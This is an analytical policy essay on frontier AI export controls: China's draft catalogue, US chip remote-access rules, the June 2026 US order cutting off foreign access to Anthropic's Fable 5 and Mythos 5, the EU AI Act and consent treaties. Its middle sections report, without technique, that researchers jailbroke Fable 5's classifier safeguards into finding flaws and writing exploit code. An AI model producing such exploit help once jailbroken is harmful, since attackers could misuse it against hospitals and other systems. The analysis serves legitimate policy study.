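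Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Swanson gives the official reasons: the rule burdened industry, caused friction with second-tier partners and "stifled American innovation". The reasons did not include a finding that the technology had become less dangerous. The older controls on chips for China stayed in force, but nothing clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips elsewhere. The Bureau only warned that training a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of a prohibited military or weapons use.

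### What China proposes to control

China has a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* [Announcement No. 48], 2026).

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts 6 prohibited AI items, which nobody could export, and 17 restricted ones. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the prohibited items in English. One is AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another is any large model that a company offers as a service after training it on "core data", a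 protected category in Chinese data law.

The restricted items need a licence. The most important one covers the core technology of large models, which includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model falls under this item if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
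- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- Its abilities are at a "global leading" level, which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

Sources differ on how these conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the proposal as covering models trained on "important data" that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. "Important data" is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. On that reading, a huge model trained only on ordinary text would need no licence. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk, which both go through the annex item by item, treat each of the three conditions as sufficient on its own. The law firm also describes exceptions to the important-data condition, including one that applies if such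 data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions.

The condition about operations has little effect for now. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations, according to ChinaTalk, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. The parameter condition already covers four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they often build very large models that activate only a small part of the network for any one task, which reduces the number of operations but not parameters.

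The top-ten condition is much vaguer. A model can qualify on overall performance, skill in a specialised field, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety, so a fairly weak model could need a licence because it is popular. The draft does not specify a ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

### Which transfers China would count as exports

China's commerce ministry explained its approach in a set of questions and answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The control on large models therefore does not apply when a Chinese company keeps the weights and foreigners use the model through an app, a website or their own software. The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a customer's device. It gave these assurances for restricted models, so they may not cover models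 on the prohibited list.

A developer would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad. The licence would be automatic where the risk is easier to control, such as on the developer's own overseas cloud. A foreign bank that wanted the weights on its own servers would therefore face a review, but it could use the same model over the internet without one.

The draft would also treat open release leniently. It would not control technology that is already public, and a developer that wants to publish new weights would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it files the form. ChinaTalk points out that companies still have a reason to publish their largest models before the catalogue becomes final. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns exporters not to rely on any of these concessions yet, because they too are only in draft.

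One duty already applies. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before each export, including exports that had begun but were not complete. They must do so in four situations:

1. They transfer ownership of the technology abroad.
2. They license it for use abroad.
3. Its owner or actual controller changes to a foreign one.
4. MOFCOM tells them to register.

The third situation resembles the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk argues that the new catalogue would let the authorities treat such a sale as an export, and that moving to Singapore would not exempt the company.

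An exporter registers by stating who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement doesn't say officials must approve the export. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. It is unclear whether they must register an open release, but ChinaTalk notes that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may include open releases.

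The public could comment until 15 November. The final catalogue had apparently not appeared by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the announcement as a consultation draft.

### Safety or bargaining power?

The ministry presents the AI items partly as a safety measure. It says controls on technologies such as AI-driven malware will "prevent misuse and abuse, ensure that AI remains under human control", in The Straits Times' translation. In the full answer, reprinted by IT之家, the ministry adds that such technology could harm national security and the common security of humanity if malicious groups obtained it. This reasoning is closer to precaution on behalf of other countries than anything in the official case for the American rules.

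Many analysts see the catalogue as a source of economic leverage. ChinaTalk calls it "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", because in recent years China has mostly used it for technologies that other countries can hardly get elsewhere, such as rare earth processing. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, approves of that use. It describes leading Chinese technologies as national assets and says that China now has bargaining chips to counter American semiconductor restrictions.

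The ban on exporting malware technology is easy to defend as protection for people in any country, including China, but the control on large models is harder to defend this way. A high rank in popularity, efficiency or safety shows that a technology is valuable, but it is little evidence that the technology is dangerous. The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A model that can attack hospitals is still dangerous when a better one exists, although a Chinese restriction would achieve less if foreigners could get the better one elsewhere.

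The automatic licence for open release also suggests that officials are not mainly worried about foreigners misusing powerful models. If they were, they would want to review publication most closely. But they propose to approve it almost at once, while reviewing the sale of weights to a single customer. The ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It describes this as help for countries building up their own AI capability, but the promise also gives those countries a reason to join. On balance, the malware ban protects both China and other countries, while the control on large models mainly protects China's commercial and strategic position.

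### The American rule on rented chips

By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The United States responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It covers remote access to computing power and does not generally stop foreigners from using American models.

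Under this rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. These are Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of chip power. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

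Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid. An operator cannot get around it by splitting the work among several data centres that function as one, because the Bureau counts them together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control can also apply when a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips and trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. If a data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the exporter has to assume that the control applies.

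The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 1,000 H100 chips for local customers and now wants to rent them all to a Chinese company. The chips stay where they are, but the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs an American licence. Centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain one.

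Officials decide on applications case by case. The Bureau exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those in online shops and social media, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule adds five destinations where advanced chips need a licence whatever their use: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau considers buyers there more likely than normal to pass the chips on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the supplier files reports. Holland & Knight also mentions a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which is not among the five in the Bureau's own summary. The Bureau says it may add countries, and that countries that tolerate evasion may face consequences such as import restrictions.

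The stated purpose is to protect the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to technologies "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security". ("Super intelligence" is now the American government's official term for AI.) In the rule itself, the Bureau fears that rivals will use the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on or disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation. Some of these dangers would also threaten third countries, but the Bureau doesn't claim to be acting on their behalf.

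Lawyers doubt that the Bureau has the authority for all of this. It used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. Congress did not pass the bill, but the Bureau issued its rule anyway. It now claims that existing rules already required a licence for some remote access, for instance when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". These assertions matter to companies that rented out chips believing it was legal, because the Bureau says that violators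 should report themselves.

The November rule also formally removed 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The Bureau replaced the chip restrictions with narrower ones but did not replace the control on weights. American export rules therefore no longer contain a general licence requirement specifically for the weights of frontier models, however much computation was used to train them.

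### One model under three sets of rules

The table shows how differently the three instruments treat a hypothetical model that has 2.5 trillion parameters and was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer used no core or important data and did not build the model for hacking. The developer is American under the two American rules and Chinese under Announcement No. 48. In the second row, a Singaporean company runs the model on its own servers in Singapore.

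| How foreigners get the model | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Announcement No. 48 (draft) | American rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access; weights stay in the home state | No licence for the weights | No licence | No licence |
| Hosted abroad | Licence, unless an exemption for trusted partners applied | Licence | No licence for the weights; a licence for any advanced chips newly sent to the Singaporean company |
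| Published openly | No licence | Automatic licence before release; no control afterwards | No licence |

Until China's catalogue is final, the Chinese developer in the second row only has to register. If it ran the model on its own cloud in Singapore instead, its Chinese licence would be automatic, but as a Chinese company it would need an American licence to obtain advanced American chips there. If it rented the chips from a local data centre, the centre would need a licence above the 12 million limit. Using advanced Chinese-designed chips such as Huawei's Ascend would also be risky, because the Bureau warned in May 2025 that this "risks violating" American export rules.

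The results also depend on the measure each government chose. If training had taken only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the Diffusion Rule would not have covered the weights, but the draft Chinese control still would, because the model has 2.5 trillion parameters. A much smaller model specialised for breaking into networks could fall below both thresholds. The Chinese draft has separate items for hacking technology that might cover it, whereas the Diffusion Rule's control on weights had only the threshold for training operations.

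None of the three instruments normally restricts foreigners' use of a model that stays on computers in the home country. In June 2026, when no general rule on remote access to models was in force, the US government used a directive to a single company to restrict such use.

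## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Anthropic said the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted partners who defend computer systems.

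Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. A way of getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

### Eighteen days

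Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance, and that the government had not objected.

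Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to give any "foreign person" access, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. The requirement did not cover Americans, but it would cover a Canadian engineer in Toronto or on a temporary visa in California,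 and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and shut both models down for everyone that night. Many people also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that every internal tool or agent that passes requests to the model might also need nationality controls.

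On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on an attached list, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model.

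Lutnick withdrew the remaining export controls on 30 June. He wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Reports conflict on what happened to Mythos 5 after that. Bove describes both models as available again to their respective users, and a notice that Anthropic posted on 1 July says that access to both is restored. But Anthropic had announced on 30 June that only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5 back, and that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. These statements are compatible if the legal restriction is considered separately from Anthropic's own limits on release. From 30 June no licence requirement applied to Mythos 5, but Anthropic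 had never offered it to the public and was still consulting the government about which partners to readmit. Foreign partners therefore probably waited longer than American ones, although no legal order kept them out. In September, the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

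### Was using a model an export?

Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes that the Bureau had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. No earlier letter is known to have targeted a particular frontier model.

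The letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in an analysis on Mondaq (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to establish interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Bureau's regulations allow it to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

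Neither provision clearly supports Lutnick's use of it. The rule on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the licence requirement covered the whole world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The Act requires an interagency and public notice process for emerging technology, and four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether his department had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

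A more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not the weights or the source code. Three of the Bureau's own advisory opinions suggest that this kind of use is not an export:

- In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing capacity over a network, and concluded that export rules did not cover the service.
- In 2011 it advised that a foreign technician who maintains a cloud provider's servers does not thereby receive an export of the customers' data. The technician might still need a licence to see other controlled technology, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.
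- In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) answered a question about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, and extended the 2009 reasoning to it.

None of these opinions was about AI, but a chatbot works much like the software in the 2014 opinion. In January 2026 the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had power over remote access.

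The letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. American law treats such a release as an export to the person's home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt counts as a release, because the Bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, collected in bulk, a technique called distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that computers run, and the regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports.

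Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that the export is the dangerous answer itself. If a model tells someone how to build a tool for cyberattacks, that answer might be controlled technology. This is a better argument, but it supports blocking certain answers, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents a broader argument for the government as one of its two readings of the order. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to write such a rule, but it does not show that the existing rules treat a conversation with a model as a transfer of the model.

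The government's case for cutting off access was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But nearly everyone affected was an ordinary customer, for whom the case was weakest.

### The lawsuit that nobody decided

One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The American company makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small firm that loses the best model for a few weeks may never catch up, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos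 5* (2026). It also argued that a model's output counts as "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some emergency trade restrictions.

Legion dropped the suit once access came back. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms the dismissal. No judge ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, so the government could send the same kind of letter again and a court would still have to decide that question.

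### What did Amazon's researchers find?

Amazon has not discussed its report in public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The administration considered the jailbreak serious. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

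Anthropic replied the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. When the company later tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

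If those results are right, a Chinese intelligence service would have gained nothing from this jailbreak that it could not already get from a Chinese model. But the results come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, and the company's first statement did not mention the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She is more independent than Anthropic, although Anthropic showed her the report.

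The government had a better argument for the cutoff than the one its supporters made. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and Amazon had shown that they could fail. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But thousands of hours of testing before the release had not produced one, and Amazon's bypass was poor evidence that anyone was close, because it yielded only what weaker models can do.

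Even less public evidence supports the risk of diversion, which is the ground the letter actually relied on. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company and that Anthropic bars use from within China. Mayer Brown still thinks that what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities gave the Bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

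### Was it political leverage?

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the Department of Defense's decision earlier in 2026 to label it a "supply-chain risk". The department had applied the label after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

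An unnamed person made the bluntest claim about leverage, telling Axios that the order was a "de-facto licensing regime" whose ultimate effect was that companies would not cross the White House. Rozenshtein mentions a "vindictive campaign" as the worst reading of events from Anthropic's point of view, but does not adopt that reading. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, points to the litigation but leaves open whether the security concern was genuine. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

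Hegseth's remark shows that at least one senior official was pleased, but not why Lutnick acted. The calls from Amazon and the other companies are enough to explain the timing. The dispute may still have affected how patient officials were with Anthropic, and it is impossible to rule that out because the law lets them act against one company without giving reasons.

### The terms of the return

During the talks, officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also undertook to do four things:

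1. Give the government early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
2. Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them.
3. Provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
4. Work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic says that these partly restate what it was already doing. The main addition may be in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A commitment about releases could mean anything from giving the government advance notice to giving it a veto.

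OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and called this a short-term step towards wider availability. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, but Semafor describes them as government-approved, which would mean that the state rather than the company decided who got access.

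This practice, in which a developer gives a model to selected organisations first, is usually called staged release. It gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic had used it voluntarily with Mythos, and some of its original Glasswing partners were foreign, but the partners that the government approved on 26 June were all American. The grounds that Lutnick cited for the order also concerned protecting the United States. A jailbroken Fable 5 could have hurt hospitals in any country, so the shutdown might have benefited foreigners too, but the letter does not cite their safety as a reason for it.

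### The order against the tests for precaution

The European Commission's tests for a precautionary measure help separate the reasonable parts of the order from the unreasonable ones, though they do not bind Washington. Readers can judge the terms of Lutnick's letter, which was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, but not the evidence behind it.

The order only partly meets the standard for evidence. The danger was real enough, given the UK AI Security Institute's results with an earlier Mythos model. But officials are supposed to evaluate a danger as fully as they can before they act, and less than 24 hours passed between Amazon's call and the letter. Acting that quickly is forgivable if testing follows, and some did. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily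 strong, which makes the original alarm look overdone. The order would be much easier to defend if officials also had secret intelligence that a foreign service was misusing the model, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

The order was disproportionate. Fear of Chinese or Russian intelligence might justify tighter checks on suspicious accounts, but it hardly justifies a ban on Canadians. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were on Fable 5 and Anthropic had vetted the organisations using Mythos 5. In the government's favour, an official says it first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and the pause lasted only 18 days.

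Lutnick may have used the nationality rule to get the model recalled completely. According to a reporter's post copied on Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the company could not offer the model at all, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." This account is second-hand, so it may be wrong. If it is accurate, Lutnick should have defended the rule as a complete recall.

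One official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently from its competitors because no other model reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. That would be a fair distinction if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic says it unlocked only what GPT-5.5 and other models do routinely. If so, the same finding should have led to the same order for those models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the administration was trying to be consistent, but a request is much milder than a ban. On the public evidence, the order fails this test, though unpublished evaluations of the other models could change that. The order also explicitly discriminated between foreigners and Americans, with no explanation of why a foreign criminal was more dangerous than an American one.

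There is no sign that anyone weighed the drawbacks of the order beforehand. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government on 14 June to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Allied countries lost a tool they used for defence. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and Lutnick did not exempt them for two weeks. Some drawbacks outlasted the order, because the new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one.

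The order was better in practice than on paper. It applied "until further notice" and gave no criteria for lifting it, and the four House members had to ask what those criteria were. But the two sides talked daily, officials eased the restriction after 14 days and ended it after 18, and the pause produced a better classifier and new tests. The missing criteria still matter because a small developer that received the same letter might wait much longer than a company with a trillion-dollar valuation, which can get a cabinet secretary's attention.

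Anthropic never denied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay supporting such a power, if used after a third-party assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The June order had neither safeguard.

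## What can the receiving country decide for itself?

Foreign governments had no say in the American order of June 2026, but they have considerable control over what enters their own territory. A receiving state can set conditions that a foreign developer must meet before offering a model there, or refuse the model altogether. Both powers come from the state's authority over its territory, and trade agreements limit them to some extent. They can only restrict access, so they don't help a country that wants a model and can't get it.

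### Entering the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed conditions for entry to the EU market. Under Article 2, it applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based.

The Act also applies to some companies that never offer anything in the EU. Suppose a German employer pays a firm in India to screen job applicants, and the firm runs its AI system in India. The Act covers the firm because the employer uses the system's output in the EU. Recital 22 gives this kind of outsourcing as an example of why the rule is needed. Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that the rule covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. The Indian firm would therefore have duties under the Act, but the developer of the underlying model would not have any just because the output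 was used in Germany.

The Act sets extra conditions for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. The developer must test such a model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

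The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, under Articles 91 to 93. It can ask the developer for documents. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require measures against the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

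This is a better precautionary procedure than the American order. Officials can test a model before they restrict it, and the same rules apply to European developers. But the procedure may be too slow when a model that millions of people already use has a dangerous flaw. A withdrawal also does not stop criminals in other countries from using the model against European hospitals.

The Act probably would not have covered an incident like the Medicare break-in either, even if the website had been European. It generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a lawyer might argue that running an agent on the open internet is such a test. But Article 2 would still require the developer to have some connection to the EU, and breaking into a website there does not obviously create one.

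### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether the company stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. The order was based on privacy law, so the Garante did not have to show that the model was dangerous.

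The DeepSeek app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores, but many people could still open the website. People in Italy could also download the model's published weights and run them on their own computers. This mattered little for a privacy order, because a local copy doesn't have to send anything to China. But if the Garante had been worried about what the model could do, the order would have achieved very little.

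The order was apparently still in force at the start of 2026, though it is unclear whether the Garante has since closed the case. Around that time, Italy's competition authority ended a separate investigation after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers might be false.

The Garante had more success with OpenAI. ChatGPT went offline in Italy at the end of March 2023 after a similar order, and returned about four weeks later with better privacy information and an age check. OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back, so the Garante could set conditions for ChatGPT's return. A small country with few paying users has less leverage, and a developer may find it cheaper to leave than to comply.

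### Treaties that make the exporter wait

Italy acted after DeepSeek's chatbot had already reached the public. Three environmental treaties avoid this delay by requiring prior informed consent, which means exporters may ship a hazardous item only after the receiving state has learned of the hazard and agreed.

The Basel Convention of 1989 applies this rule to hazardous waste. The exporting state must notify the importing state in writing, or make the exporter do so, and may not let the shipment start until it has written consent. It must also notify the states the waste will pass through, and they can refuse too. Even with consent, the exporting state must stop the shipment if it has reason to believe that the importer won't handle the waste safely. For states that accept it, an amendment in force since 2019 also bans exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to poorer ones.

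The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, which covers pesticides and industrial chemicals, uses a shared list, so governments do not have to assess every shipment. According to the convention text (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2014), a chemical can become a candidate for listing once countries in two different regions have banned or severely restricted it. A developing country can also propose a pesticide that is causing problems under local conditions. After a committee of experts reviews the chemical, the member states decide whether to list it. If they do, each has nine months to say whether it will accept imports.

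A country that refuses a listed chemical must refuse it from every source and stop making it for its own market. This prevents governments from using the treaty to protect domestic producers. An AI treaty could copy the rule, but it would be harder to apply because models differ from one developer to another, while a chemical is the same whoever makes it. Officials would have to judge whether a domestic model was as dangerous as the foreign one they had refused.

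Under the Rotterdam Convention, if a country doesn't say whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, others may not export the chemical to it unless the country has already registered the chemical, has used or imported it before without banning it, or gives explicit consent when asked. This protection begins six months after the secretariat reports the missing reply and lasts only a year.

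The third treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, covers living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds. China belongs to all three treaties, but the United States has ratified none, which is a poor sign for any similar treaty on frontier AI.

### One shipment under the Cartagena Protocol

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to send a new variety of genetically modified maize to Kenya, where farmers will plant it. The protocol, which parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2000) adopted in Montreal, would take the shipment through these steps:

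1. Brazil notifies the responsible Kenyan authority in writing, or requires the company to do so. The notice describes the modification, the intended use, the quantity and safe handling. It includes a risk assessment and says whether Brazil has banned the maize and why. Brazilian law must require the company's information to be accurate.
2. Kenya acknowledges the notice within 90 days and says whether it appears complete. It may follow its own rules if they are consistent with the protocol. Otherwise it tells the company whether to wait for written consent or whether it may ship after at least 90 days without any.
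3. Kenya makes sure that someone assesses the risks. It can require the company to do the work and pay for it.
4. If written consent is necessary, Kenya has 270 days from receiving the notice to approve the import, attach conditions or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information, which stops the clock, or extend the deadline by a defined period. It must give reasons unless it consents unconditionally.
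5. If Kenya misses a deadline, its silence does not count as consent.
6. Kenya can change its decision later in light of new scientific information. The company can also ask for a review if circumstances or the evidence change, and Kenya must answer within 90 days.

Article 10(6) applies when scientists cannot tell Kenya how harmful the maize might be. Lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate" to avoid or minimise possible harm. Kenya may therefore refuse the maize without proof that it is dangerous, but it does not have to. An annex adds that a lack of knowledge should not necessarily be taken to show either that a risk exists or that it doesn't.

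The protocol gives the receiving state more freedom than the WTO's rule on provisional food-safety measures, which requires a government to look for the missing information. Under the protocol, the exporter can instead ask for a review when new evidence appears. This is fair if the exporter knows the product best, but a refusal could last for years if neither side pays for further research.

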